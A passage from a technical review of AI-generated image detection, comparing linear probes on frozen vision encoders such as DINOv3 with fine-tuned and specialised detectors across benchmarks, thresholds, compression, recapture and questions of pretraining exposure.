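| Perception Encoder | LoRA, rank 4 | 81.0% | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Perception Encoder | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.1% | 63.5% | 89.1% |
| DINOv3 | Frozen | 96.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| DINOv3 | LoRA, rank 4 | 95.4% | 80.3% | 97.7% |
| DINOv3 | LoRA, rank 8 | 92.8% | 71.8% | 94.5% |

LoRA lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with the largest drop for Perception Encoder on Chameleon. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on one generator overwrites the encoder's broad knowledge of synthetic images. Strictly, LoRA leaves the original weights intact and adds a correction that a developer can remove. But the classifier receives only the corrected features, which can lack information that the original features had.

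More adaptation did not always make results worse. On Chameleon, rank 8 did worse than rank 4 for Perception Encoder and DINOv3 but better for MetaCLIP 2. On AIGIHolmes, DINOv3 at rank 4 slightly outperformed the frozen probe.

Guo and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy with ReMoT, their detector that uses features from several layers of a frozen DINOv3. Adding rank-8 LoRA cut its average accuracy over eight groups of benchmarks from 91.2% to 70.5%, and its accuracy on Chameleon from 90.2% to 57.4%.

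By contrast, the result of Cozzolino and colleagues favors fine-tuning. They also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and adding LoRA to the 7B DINOv3 model raised its average AUC over ten generators from 98.8% to 99.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from Firefly and Stable Diffusion 3, the two generators on which the frozen model was weakest. On Firefly, the AUC rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which means the chance that a random fake scored below a random photograph fell by two thirds. The AUC rose from 96.2% to 98.7% on Stable Diffusion 3 and fell slightly on FLUX and DALL-E 3.

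### Why the LoRA results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the metric, since Zhou and colleagues report accuracy and Cozzolino and colleagues report AUC. If LoRA improves the ranking but shifts all the scores, AUC can rise while accuracy falls. Reporting both measures for the same detectors would show how much this matters. The metric can't explain the damage from fine-tuning in general, since the fully trained CLIP of 2023 was also much worse at ranking.

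The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test images. For DINOv3, the large losses in the table are on Chameleon. On AIGIHolmes, whose fakes come straight from known generators, LoRA raised accuracy by 0.5 points at rank 4 and lowered it by 2.7 points at rank 8. Cozzolino and colleagues also took their fakes from known generators, so the two sets of results are fairly close for this kind of image.

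The training images came from the same generator, but Cozzolino and colleagues used the version of GenImage without the file-format differences. Fine-tuning can make an encoder more sensitive to JPEG traces, while a frozen encoder's sensitivity stays fixed. The shortcut should therefore harm a fine-tuned detector more, although nobody in these studies ran LoRA on both versions. Guo and colleagues randomly compressed images during training, but only with a probability of 0.15, which leaves most of the difference in place.

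*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a stricter way to remove such shortcuts. It pairs each photograph with an aligned synthetic image and applies every random compression, blur or colour change identically to both, so the detector cannot use differences in this processing to tell them apart. The method uses LoRA with rank 8 and α = 1, which under the usual convention multiplies the correction BA by 1/8. Guo and colleagues used the same rank with α = 16, which multiplies it by 2. The amount of adaptation can therefore differ considerably between detectors that use rank-8 LoRA, and it also depends on the learning rate and length of training.

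The length of training may be especially important. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) write that studies of frozen probes and of parameter-efficient fine-tuning "reach opposite conclusions", and they examine when to stop training. They trained DINOv3 with rank-32 LoRA for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), regularly measured its AUC on Chameleon, which was not in the training set, and kept the version with the highest score. This version generalized better than a frozen encoder and outperformed both the version at the end of the epoch and the one they would have chosen using held-out images from the training distribution.

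This suggests that a little fine-tuning can help before more reduces performance. For comparison, ReMoT's standard training run lasts ten epochs. Held-out images from the training distribution don't reliably reveal the decline, because a detector that has learned the quirks of the training generators also does well on them. The developer therefore needs labelled images from outside that distribution to decide when to stop, and Chameleon can no longer serve as an independent test of the resulting detector.

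Fine-tuning can also help on internet images. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* reports 97.2% across nine sets of these images for ARA (anchor-regularized adaptation), which adapts DINOv3, and 94.3% for the frozen probe. On Chameleon alone, the figures are 95.4% and 91.7%. So changing the encoder does not always cause the losses that Zhou and colleagues measured. Such losses can occur when a developer fine-tunes on one generator without a safeguard, and freezing is the simplest safeguard.

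### New encoders in older detectors

If a detector's performance depends mostly on its encoder, specialised detectors should improve with a better one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three detectors. Effort keeps the main components of the encoder's weights fixed and trains only in the remaining directions. AIDE combines features of the overall content with features from patches selected by texture. DDA is trained on photographs and copies of them that have passed through the compression and decoding stages of a diffusion model.

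| Detector | Encoder | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGIHolmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | CLIP (original) | 80.7% | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Effort | MetaCLIP 2 | 74.8% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| Effort | Perception Encoder | 85.6% | 76.1% | 92.4% |
| AIDE | ResNet and ConvNeXt (original) | 76.8% | 57.4% | 97.0% |
| AIDE | MetaCLIP 2 | 83.4% | 70.9% | 92.2% |
| AIDE | Perception Encoder | 88.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
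| DDA | DINOv2 (original) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 96.3% |
| DDA | MetaCLIP 2 | 55.7% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| DDA | Perception Encoder | 53.4% | 55.9% | 65.9% |
| DDA | DINOv3 | 57.2% | 75.1% | 71.3% |

With Perception Encoder, AIDE gained 34 points on Chameleon and Effort gained 17, which is good evidence that the encoder matters. But on all three benchmarks, every modified detector scored below the plain linear probe on the same encoder. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detectors' specialised parts keep the classifier from using all the information in the features.

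That conclusion is convincing for Effort and AIDE as tested, but less so for DDA, which fell almost to chance on GenImage with every new encoder. The original DDA score comes from released weights, while the modified versions needed new training, and settings that suit DINOv2 may suit the other encoders badly. ARA, designed around DINOv3, does beat the plain probe, so a specialised design need not be a bottleneck.

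### Getting more out of a frozen encoder

Other researchers keep the encoder frozen and change how the detector uses it. In ReMoT, Guo and colleagues run an image and its wavelet transform through the same frozen DINOv3 weights. The two are processed separately for the first nine of 24 layers. In the remaining layers, each patch of one can use information from patches at nearby positions in the other, and a few summary tokens exchange information about the whole image.

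A fusion query, which is a trained vector of 1,024 numbers, passes through the encoder alongside both versions. At every layer, the encoder's frozen attention adds information from both versions to the query, but the query cannot alter their features. A linear head then classifies the query's final state. The query and the head together have 3,074 trained parameters, compared with about 2.37 million when the team added LoRA.

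ReMoT averaged 91.2% over the eight benchmark groups, against 84.2% for a linear probe on the last layer. In ablations (tests with parts of the design removed), a query that read only the ordinary picture reached 86.6%, and the wavelet version alone reached 68.0%. Using both without letting them exchange information gave 87.0%, so most of the improvement depends on the exchange. The gain was uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 84.1% on Mirage-Test, which includes anime images, but stayed at about 96% on EvalGEN, which has only fakes.

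ReMoT requires very little training, but it is more complex than a simple probe because it modifies the encoder's attention and processes two versions of every image. The position-selection method of Huang and colleagues is simpler, but its results are mixed. In the comparison that includes ARA, it scored higher than the plain DINOv3 probe on internet images (95.5% against 94.3%) but lower on the average of four laboratory benchmarks (90.4% against 92.7%).

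#### Starting from a text description

Semantic Prototype Calibration, the method that *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* introduced, changes only the starting point of the linear head, which here has one list of weights per class. The lists begin as the text features of "AI generated" and "a real photo" instead of random numbers. If p_fake and p_real are the two lists and b_fake and b_real the matching constants, the detector's score before the sigmoid is

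f(x) · (p_fake − p_real) + b_fake − b_real

The finished detector has the same form as an ordinary probe and costs the same to run.

On the nine sets of internet images, this raised Perception Encoder from 84.8% to 92.9%, still below the plain DINOv3 probe's 94.3%. A newer image-text encoder, MoEViE, rose from 81.4% to 98.5%, but part of its gain came from a lower learning rate, since a randomly initialised head at that rate reached 87.9%. The text features also worked without any training on labelled images, reaching 86.5% for Perception Encoder and 91.6% for MoEViE, each higher than the same encoder's ordinary probe.

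The starting point matters, even though fitting a linear probe is a convex problem with no poor local solutions, because training probably stops well before the optimum and leaves the weights near where they began. It lasts only two epochs, at a learning rate 50 times lower than for the ordinary probe. An experiment with the two descriptions swapped supports this explanation: Perception Encoder scored 38.7%, worse than chance, even though it trained on the same correctly labelled images.

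The method also needs an encoder that already associates AI-made images with the right words. From a set of candidate phrases, MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder and MoEViE matched the fakes in Chameleon most closely with "AI generated", and all three improved. OpenCLIP matched them most closely with "modern design", and its average over internet and laboratory images fell from 69.2% to 61.3%. SigLIP 2, another image-text model, matched them most closely with "genuine" and did not change.

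#### Choosing the training images

SSAFE, the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps the ordinary probe and selects a small training set from clusters of similar generators. It finds the clusters using the maximum mean discrepancy between generators, which compares how similar images are within each generator to how similar they are across the two. It then picks widely separated generators from each cluster.

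The comparison with a much larger training set did not isolate the effect of this selection, because the photographs also differed. A better control is a random choice of eight generators with the same total of 10,000 images. Averaged over ten runs, the random choice scored 86.3% on AIGIBench, against 89.4% for the selected set. On RealWorldBench, a test set the team built from recent photographs and outputs of 28 generators, the random choice scored 94.9% and the selected set 96.4%. Training on all 50,000 candidate images gave 90.3% on AIGIBench and 96.0% on RealWorldBench, so the selected set performed about as well with a fifth of the data.

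The training photographs had a much larger effect. A probe trained on 50,000 images from OpenFake, a collection covering 35 generation methods, flagged 94.9% of the fakes in RealWorldBench but classified only 29.7% of the photographs as real. With the same frozen encoder, training on the selected set, which includes recent high-resolution photographs, raised the share of photographs classified as real to 98.3% and left the share of fakes flagged nearly unchanged.

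#### Working with few labels

When a new generator appears, a developer may have only a few dozen examples of its output. *Images as Tables* (Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) addresses this case by replacing the linear head with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows in small tables. A frozen DINOv3 base model turns each image into 768 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to a row of 500. TabPFN takes the labelled rows and a new row as input and predicts the new row's label. The developer can therefore adapt the detector by adding labelled rows, without changing any weights.

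TabPFN reached 78% accuracy when trained on 25 fakes from each of the eight GenImage generators and an equal number of photographs. Walter and colleagues compared it with LATTE, a detector that tracks how an image changes during a diffusion model's denoising steps. TabPFN was up to 8.2% more accurate than LATTE at the smaller training sizes that both methods used, but 7.4% less accurate at the largest, 625 fakes per generator. At that size, when they trained each detector on one generator and tested it on one, TabPFN was more accurate in 54 of 64 pairings.

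Training on more examples from one generator did not always improve accuracy on others. Increasing the number of examples from 25 to 625 often raised accuracy on the training generator above 90% but lowered it on some others. A classifier can therefore overfit to one generator even when the encoder is frozen. A small neural network trained on the same DINOv3 features was weaker than TabPFN with few labels but became competitive with more, so TabPFN's advantage is mainly in the first few hundred examples.

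Larger heads have given inconsistent results elsewhere. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, replacing the linear head with a two-layer network raised MoEViE's accuracy on internet images from 81.4% to 90.2%. With Perception Encoder, the same change made almost no difference on internet images and lowered accuracy on the laboratory benchmarks from 95.2% to 90.1%.

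The word "frozen" gives little indication of how large these additions are. TabPFN needs no training on images, but it adds a second pretrained model to the detector, and the version Walter and colleagues used accepts at most 10,000 labelled examples. Papers on LoRA often call the encoder frozen because its original weights stay fixed, even though its features change. One example is the detector of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, which has 28.35 million trained parameters, about 7,000 times as many as a linear probe on the largest DINOv3.

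## Tests on images collected from the internet

In most of the experiments so far, researchers generated the fakes themselves, so they knew which generator had made each one. They don't have that information for fakes collected from the internet. Whoever posted an image may have used any generator at any settings and then retouched the result by hand, and the platform has usually resized and recompressed the file. The labels are also uncertain, because researchers have to infer them from where or how someone posted the image.

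### The collections and their labels

Four collections appear in most of these tests. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) introduced WildRF, a collection of images from Reddit, X and Facebook. Its compilers found photographs through hashtags such as #photography and #nofilter, and fakes through hashtags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) reports that WildRF has 2,150 real and 2,150 AI-made images from Reddit, 340 of each from X and 160 of each from Facebook, and that the images date from 2017 to 2024.

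SocialRF and CommunityAI are part of AIGIBench, a benchmark introduced in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025). AIGIBench's developers collected the images by crawling social media and AI communities. In *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) report that the images in CommunityAI and the fourth collection, Chameleon, come from art communities such as ArtStation and Civitai.

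*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced Chameleon, a benchmark whose fakes are meant to be hard for people to spot. The paper points out that older benchmarks use simple prompts, whereas convincing images in online communities often take hundreds or thousands of manual adjustments. *MiraGe* (2025) adds that AI artists and photographers refined Chameleon's fakes by hand and that its images have resolutions up to 4K.

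Labeling images by hashtag makes detector scores less informative. If 3% of the labels in a collection are wrong, a perfect detector scores 97%. Hashtags also select fakes whose makers openly call them AI-made, so a collection like WildRF contains few images that someone is passing off as news photographs. And people who tag a picture #streetphotography probably choose different subjects from people who tag one #midjourney, so a detector can raise its score somewhat by recognizing subject matter alone.

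### Results on the four collections

Zhou and colleagues tested their 2026 probes on all four collections, again trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and GenImage photographs. The probe on frozen DINOv3 averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 85.0% for DDA, the best specialised detector, and 61.7% for the 2023 CLIP method. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of photographs that the detector labelled real, then the percentage of fakes that it flagged.

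| Detector | Chameleon | WildRF | CommunityAI | Average accuracy, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, linear probe | 93.3 / 89.5 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 94.9 / 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 97.0 / 94.8 | 67.9 / 99.4 | 96.6 / 97.5 | 89.9 |
| MetaCLIP 2, linear probe | 94.8 / 91.3 | 47.8 / 97.9 | 92.6 / 95.4 | 84.2 |
| Original MetaCLIP, linear probe | 37.3 / 91.4 | 46.1 / 92.3 | 35.3 / 93.3 | 65.4 |
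| DINOv2, linear probe | 62.8 / 58.0 | 64.3 / 77.2 | 60.6 / 56.2 | 63.6 |
| 2023 CLIP method | 76.3 / 44.1 | 69.3 / 63.7 | 77.8 / 49.5 | 61.7 |
| DDA | 94.0 / 70.8 | 89.9 / 90.8 | 96.8 / 72.5 | 85.0 |
| NPR | 99.9 / 4.6 | 98.0 / 24.3 | 99.8 / 7.6 | 56.0 |

The table omits SocialRF because its published figures seem to contain a copying error. For all eleven specialised detectors, the share of SocialRF fakes flagged matches the detector's average accuracy on CommunityAI to within 0.1 points, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The error would change the overall averages by about a point at most, far less than the gap between DINOv3 and DDA. The frozen probes' SocialRF figures do not have this problem, and DINOv3 scored 94.3% on that dataset.

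NPR, which uses relations between neighbouring pixels, labels nearly everything real, much as CNNDetection did with diffusion images. MetaCLIP 2 has the opposite problem on WildRF, where it flagged 97.9% of the fakes but labelled only 47.8% of the photographs real. At those rates, if 1% of the images in a feed were AI-made, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Its balanced accuracy of 72.8% looks mediocre but doesn't show that the detector is unusable at its ordinary threshold. Averaging over the four collections hides the problem further, because MetaCLIP 2 does well on the two from art communities.

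Perception Encoder had the same fault to a lesser degree, wrongly flagging a third of WildRF photographs and a quarter of SocialRF photographs. Only DINOv3 kept both kinds of error low in every collection, but it still wrongly flagged between 5% and 7% of the photographs in each, which is too many for a platform where fakes are rare.

### Misplaced thresholds

A high false positive rate can mean that the features do not separate photographs from fakes, or only that the threshold is in the wrong place. To distinguish the two, we can use results from Lee and colleagues, who trained a Perception Encoder probe on the 45,000 images of the AIGI-Holmes training set, whose photographs come from the older collections LSUN, ImageNet and COCO. On SocialRF, the probe flagged 99.5% of the fakes but labelled only 41.8% of the photographs real. Its ranking was much better, with an average precision of 95.3%.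 On CommunityAI, it labelled 66.0% of the photographs real and had an average precision of 99.5%. Most photographs therefore scored below most fakes, but many still scored above the threshold of 0.5.

The team then added 5,000 recent, high-quality photographs, mostly from stock-photo sites, to the training set, but no new fakes. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 96.3% on SocialRF and from 82.8% to 94.9% on CommunityAI. On CommunityAI, average precision, which depends only on how the scores rank the images, fell slightly from 99.5% to 98.7%, so the accuracy gain there came entirely from a change in where the decision boundary lay relative to the scores. On SocialRF, the ranking also improved.

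In Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, there is a mathematical account of why the threshold moves. When a detector has trained on equal numbers of real and fake images, its raw score f(x), before the sigmoid, estimates how much more likely an image x is among the training fakes than among the training photographs:

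f(x) ≈ log [P_train(x | fake) / P_train(x | real)]

For new material in which the classes are again equally common, the best score would be f(x) + Δ(x), where

Δ(x) = log [P_test(x | fake) / P_train(x | fake)] − log [P_test(x | real) / P_train(x | real)]

If Δ(x) is roughly the same for every image, adding one constant to all the scores corrects the threshold without retraining. Yang and colleagues estimated this constant from about 100 labelled images of each test set. Average accuracy for the 2023 CLIP method rose from 78.4% to 86.4% on a 16-generator benchmark. For RINE, which also uses CLIP features, it rose from 81.8% to 97.9% on GenImage.

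Yang and colleagues assume that only the fakes change and the photographs stay the same, which makes the second term of Δ(x) zero. This assumption fits older detectors, which miss new fakes. For the newer image-text encoders, the results on SocialRF and WildRF suggest that the errors come from the second term, because the photographs changed and the detector misclassified them as AI-generated as a result. A single constant can still help, but a developer has to estimate it from photographs like those the detector will be used on.

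A version of the method for unlabelled images did nearly as well, reaching 86.2% with the 2023 CLIP method. In its basic form, it sets the threshold at the mean score, which is reasonable on a benchmark with as many fakes as photographs. If only 1% of the images were fake, the mean would lie among the photographs' scores, and the detector would flag a large share of the photographs as fake.

False positive rates can also change for reasons that are hard to trace. Zhou and colleagues trained probes for the same encoders on the same images in their 2025 and 2026 papers. The Perception Encoder probe labelled 52.1% of SocialRF photographs real in the 2025 paper and 75.1% in the 2026 paper, and the MetaCLIP 2 probe labelled 41.6% and 65.9% real. The share of fakes flagged changed by less than two percentage points for both. The papers describe the probe's input features slightly differently, which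 may explain the change. A published false positive rate for such a probe is a poor guide to the rate someone rebuilding it will get.

Lee and colleagues report 98.3% for photographs in RealWorldBench, but this figure also needs qualification. Some of the test photographs come from Pexels and Pixabay, which also supplied training photographs. The images are different, but they may have been processed similarly. The rest include pictures from 20 iPhone and Samsung Galaxy models. The paper reports over 11,000 of these pictures, but its counts by device add up to 1,093.

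### Whether the encoders had seen the test images

All four collections are older than DINOv3, so its training data may have included some of the test images or copies of them. The same is true of Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2 for at least the older collections. Training without captions doesn't teach an encoder which images are fake, but the encoder may still represent images from its training data differently from new ones.

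To test whether DINOv3's success depends on having seen the test images in training, Zhou and colleagues built WebAIG-25 in 2025. For the fakes, they used images posted to Reddit's Midjourney forum after the encoders' training had ended. For the photographs, they used private pictures of campus scenes that had never been online. DINOv3 labelled 97.5% of the photographs real and flagged 91.4% of the fakes, an average of 94.5%, which is about the same as on the public collections. It therefore does not need to have seen the test images to classify them well. It may still have learned from earlier Midjourney images, because the generator had been popular for years.

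The other encoders did much worse, with Perception Encoder falling to 68.1% and MetaCLIP 2 to 51.4%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that most modern encoders depend on earlier exposure to the data. Perception Encoder's errors suggest a different explanation. It still flagged 91.7% of the new fakes, close to its 94.8% on Chameleon, but labelled only 44.4% of the photographs real. It also did badly on SocialRF photographs, which had been public. A threshold unsuited to casual photographs explains both results without assuming that the encoder recognised images from its training. MetaCLIP 2 differs because the share of fakes it flagged also dropped, to 75.4%.

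The section on what the features respond to takes up the broader evidence on pretraining exposure.

### Independent comparisons

The 94.0% average comes from one research group, and the closest check by another is the 94.3% that the frozen DINOv3 probe scored across nine sets of internet images in the comparison with ARA. Lee and colleagues got a less favourable result with DINOv3 large, a smaller model. They trained probes on 40,000 AIGIBench images and tested them on the benchmark without its face swaps. Perception Encoder reached 95.4%, SigLIP 2 87.4% and DINOv3 83.8%, and the DINOv3 probe wrongly flagged a fifth of the photographs. The low false positive rate in the four collections may therefore hold only for the largest DINOv3 model.

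*The Generalization Gap in Synthetic Image Detection* (Goria and Negri) compares nine kinds of features by training a linear classifier on each, with no fine-tuning. When the training and test images both came from OpenFake, CLIP features had an AUC of 0.962 and DINOv2 features 0.910. On AIGIBench, classifiers trained only on GAN images had AUCs of 0.606 with CLIP and 0.532 with DINOv2. Adding diffusion images to the training set raised these to 0.749 and 0.631.

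These losses are large, but they don't measure transfer alone, because both the training set and the test set changed between the two experiments. They also come from older encoders. Lee and colleagues report an average precision of 75.6% on AIGIBench for the 2023 CLIP method, which is consistent with Goria and Negri's CLIP results, but 95.3% for a detector that uses Perception Encoder and was trained on a comparable mix of GAN and diffusion images. The two studies suggest that freezing an encoder is little guarantee of good performance by itself, and that most of the recent improvement comes from newer encoders.

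Goria and Negri also cite OpenFake's test of a SwinV2 network on social-media images. The network had an F1 score of 0.86 when trained on OpenFake but 0.08 when trained on GenImage. (F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged images that are fake, and 1 is perfect.) Zhou and colleagues also trained their DINOv3 probe on GenImage, yet it worked on social-media images. The comparison is loose because the test images differ, but the gap in performance is very wide.

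Most people who need a detector download one instead of training it. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 ready-made versions of 16 detectors on 12 datasets. They used every detector as released, with a threshold of 0.5. The best, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% (78.0% in one table, which leaves out two of its versions). The worst averaged 37.5%, and the 2023 CLIP method averaged 40.7%.

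A detector's rank on one dataset did not reliably predict its rank on another. The rank correlation between pairs of datasets, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.01 to 0.87 with a median of 0.52. Performance also depended heavily on training data. Versions of AIDE with the same design but different training images differed by about 50 points on one collection of recent generators. Ren and colleagues also found cases with an AUC above 0.8 and an accuracy below 50%, which again suggests a problem with the threshold.

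The detectors did very badly on newer commercial and open generators, averaging 18% accuracy on Firefly v4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7. These figures are so far below 50% that they are probably the percentage of fakes flagged. The paper also wrongly presents Chameleon as the output of a single model of that name and wrongly lists the 2023 CLIP method among frequency-based detectors. More importantly, it does not test a linear probe on a 2025 encoder, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results for DINOv3. It does show that a practitioner who downloads a well-known detector should not expect accuracy close to the published figure.

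For older detectors, resetting the threshold may not be enough. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running detectors under common conditions, reproduced most of their published results on five image benchmarks. On Chameleon, however, every detector did much worse, and average precision was often close to chance. A detector that ranks images that poorly is not useful at any threshold.

### Compression, screens and messaging apps

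Images collected from the internet have been altered in many different ways. To measure the effect of each change separately, Cozzolino and colleagues applied JPEG compression, resizing, blur and noise to the test images for their 2026 detector, which was built on the largest DINOv3 and trained without any such processing. Balanced accuracy stayed fairly stable under resizing and under compression down to a JPEG quality of 55, which leaves visible damage. Strong blur or noise made the detector miss noticeably more fakes, but it rarely labeled real photographs as fake in any condition.

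Zhou and colleagues varied JPEG quality from 95 to 65 and blur from light to strong on GenImage and Chameleon. The newer encoders held up better than the older ones, whose accuracy fluctuated sharply, especially on Chameleon. Among the newer encoders, Perception Encoder was the most sensitive to blur, and its accuracy dropped to 77.8% at the strongest setting. All the probes had the same simple design, so the robustness must come from the encoders.

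RRDataset, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, is harder. It includes original digital images, images recaptured from a screen or a print, and images sent through social apps. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results on it, again listing first the photographs labelled real and then the fakes flagged.

| Detector | Original | Recaptured | Sent through apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, linear probe | 95.1 / 93.0 | 96.4 / 64.7 | 98.0 / 71.2 |
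| MetaCLIP 2, linear probe | 78.4 / 93.9 | 79.1 / 71.9 | 93.0 / 71.3 |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 92.5 / 94.9 | 91.3 / 54.8 | 98.9 / 68.5 |
| SigLIP 2, linear probe | 87.1 / 93.1 | 88.5 / 55.9 | 49.0 / 70.4 |
| DDA | 94.2 / 89.5 | 96.1 / 29.8 | 93.3 / 53.2 |
| NPR | 95.7 / 74.9 | 95.5 / 8.3 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

DINOv3 missed 7% of the original fakes, 35% after recapture and 29% after sharing. The specialised detectors' detection rates fell far more, and NPR went from flagging three quarters of the fakes to almost none. Recapturing an image requires only a phone and a screen, so missing a third of recaptured fakes is a serious weakness even when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

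Zhou and colleagues describe MetaCLIP 2 as the leader here, with about 72% of fakes detected in both conditions. However, it also wrongly flagged 21% of the recaptured real photographs, compared with 4% for DINOv3. DINOv3 leads on balanced accuracy in both conditions, with 80.6% against MetaCLIP 2's 75.5% after recapture and 84.6% against 82.2% after sharing.

After the images were shared, DINOv3's false positive rate fell from 4.9% to 2.0%, but it missed more fakes. Its scores for both real and fake images had apparently shifted towards "real". If so, a lower threshold would recover some of the missed fakes, but it is unclear how many because the published results give accuracy at only one threshold and no AUC. SigLIP 2's scores for real photographs shifted towards "fake", and it wrongly flagged half of them, so the same correction would not suit every encoder.

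DINOv3 flagged 97.5% of the fakes in WildRF, even though they had also passed through social platforms. These fakes may be easier to detect, since most are from Reddit and their makers tagged them as AI art. The apps may also compress images more heavily than Reddit does.

### Edited regions

The results above are for images made entirely by a generator. Many misleading pictures are photographs in which someone has replaced one object or face. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on BR-Gen, a collection of such local edits, the four newer encoders flagged between 45% and 62% of the edited images. DINOv3 flagged 59.2%, 61.3% and 45.0% of the images made with the three editing tools.

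Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging features over the whole image. The effect is easy to calculate for a linear probe, because the image's score is the average of its squares' scores. Suppose an image has 196 squares, and take invented raw scores of −2 for each untouched square and +4 for each edited one. If the edit covers 20 squares, about a tenth of the picture, the average is (176 × −2 + 20 × 4) / 196, or about −1.4. This is below zero, so the detector labels the image real. The edit would have to cover more than a third of the picture to bring the average above zero. Real encoders mix information between squares, so the dilution is less regular than in this example.

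To support this explanation, Zhou and colleagues cite Effort, a detector designed to amplify anomalies, which flagged 77% to 80% of the edited images. This is weak evidence, because Effort labelled only 17.9% of the photographs in WildRF and 39.4% of those in Chameleon as real. A detector that flags most photographs will also flag most edited ones, and the BR-Gen results include no unedited photographs for comparison.

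Face swaps give similar results. The Perception Encoder probe that Lee and colleagues trained on their selected 10,000 images was 52% to 70% accurate on the five face-swapping methods in AIGIBench. It was more than 94% accurate on every whole-image generator in the benchmark except Imagen 3. Average precision on the face swaps ranged from 69% to 94%, so for some methods the features contain a usable signal that is lost at the chosen threshold. Scoring each square separately and keeping the highest score would avoid the dilution, but any one of a genuine photograph's 196 squares could then cause a false alarm.

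## Experiments on what the features respond to

Linear probes can detect images from generators that were absent from the probes' training data. There are two main explanations. The first is that the encoder's pretraining data included AI-generated images. These have spread across the web since about 2022, so a recent encoder has processed many of them and may have learned to represent them differently from photographs. The second is that generated images differ statistically from photographs in ways that any sufficiently rich encoder captures, even if its training data contained no AI-generated images.

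The two explanations lead to different predictions. If exposure matters most, an encoder should do badly on kinds of images that were not yet on the web when its developers collected their data. Detection should recover with an encoder trained on newer web data, and get worse if developers start removing AI images from that data. If the statistical difference matters most, an old encoder should keep working on new generators as long as their images differ from photographs in the same way. Once generators remove that difference, newer web data would not help much.

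### Matching AI images with text

Zhou and colleagues argue that the models were exposed to AI-generated images during training. They counted web addresses from Civitai and Liblib, two sites where people share AI images and image models, in the Common Crawl web archive and found a rapid increase from 2023. People often mention in a caption that a picture is AI-made, so an image-text model trained on recent web data could learn to link such pictures with words like "AI generated".

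To test this, the team compared the features of AI-made images with those of a pool of phrases, without training a classifier. The pool included phrases about authenticity ("AI generated", "authentic"), phrases about ordinary content ("portrait", "sunset") and names of generators and datasets. The table shows the closest phrase for the fakes in Chameleon and for 3,000 images posted to Reddit's Midjourney forum in late 2025, after every encoder in the test had been released. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the same encoder.

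| Encoder | Released | Closest phrase, Chameleon | Closest phrase, new Midjourney images | Probe accuracy, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | February 2021 | "modern design" | "urban" | 60.2% |
| SigLIP | March 2023 | "unaltered" | "fake" | 60.6% |
| MetaCLIP | September 2023 | "AI generated" | "midjourney_images" | 64.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | February 2025 | "genuine" | "urban" | 85.9% |
| Perception Encoder | April 2025 | "AI generated" | "midjourney_images" | 95.9% |
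| MetaCLIP 2 | July 2025 | "AI generated" | "midjourney_images" | 93.0% |

Zhou and colleagues call the Midjourney matches "definitive evidence" of exposure, but some matches are clearly accidental. CLIP's second-closest phrase for the Midjourney images was also "midjourney_images", although CLIP is older than Midjourney. That match had a similarity score of only 0.26, however, while the matches for the two MetaCLIP models and Perception Encoder scored 0.60 to 0.94. It is hard to see how an encoder could link these pictures with "AI generated" so strongly unless its training data had paired similar pictures with similar words.

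The accuracy of text features used as a classifier supports this. For both Perception Encoder and MoEViE, the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" alone gave better results on internet images than an ordinary probe, so photographs must match the second phrase better than fakes do. The meaning of the phrases matters. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, when training started from "AI art" and "real", Perception Encoder kept most of its improvement and scored 90.9% on internet images. When training started from "sunset" and "landscape", it scored 79.1%, below the 84.8% of an ordinary probe.

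This does not show that probes need such a link. The original MetaCLIP matches fakes to "AI generated", but its probe performs poorly. The probe flags most of Chameleon's photographs as well as most of its fakes, so the poor performance may come from a badly placed threshold.

SigLIP 2's results are harder to explain by exposure. Zhou and colleagues say the model fails to match fakes with "AI generated" because of its training data, the WebLI dataset, which they date to 2022, before the surge in AI images. But the SigLIP 2 probe averaged 82.2% on the four internet collections, close to MetaCLIP 2's 84.2%, and it beat MetaCLIP 2 on the newer generators in AIGIHolmes by 97.3% to 94.2%. If WebLI did contain few diffusion images, a probe can do well even when the underlying model has seen few of them. Captions can explain why text features work as a ready-made classifier, but they cannot explain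 the success of DINOv3, which learned from images alone.

### DINOv3 trained on satellite images

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of the 7B DINOv3 model with the same architecture by fitting the same linear probe to each. Meta trained one version on 1,689 million images, mostly from the web, and the other on 493 million satellite images, none of them AI-generated.

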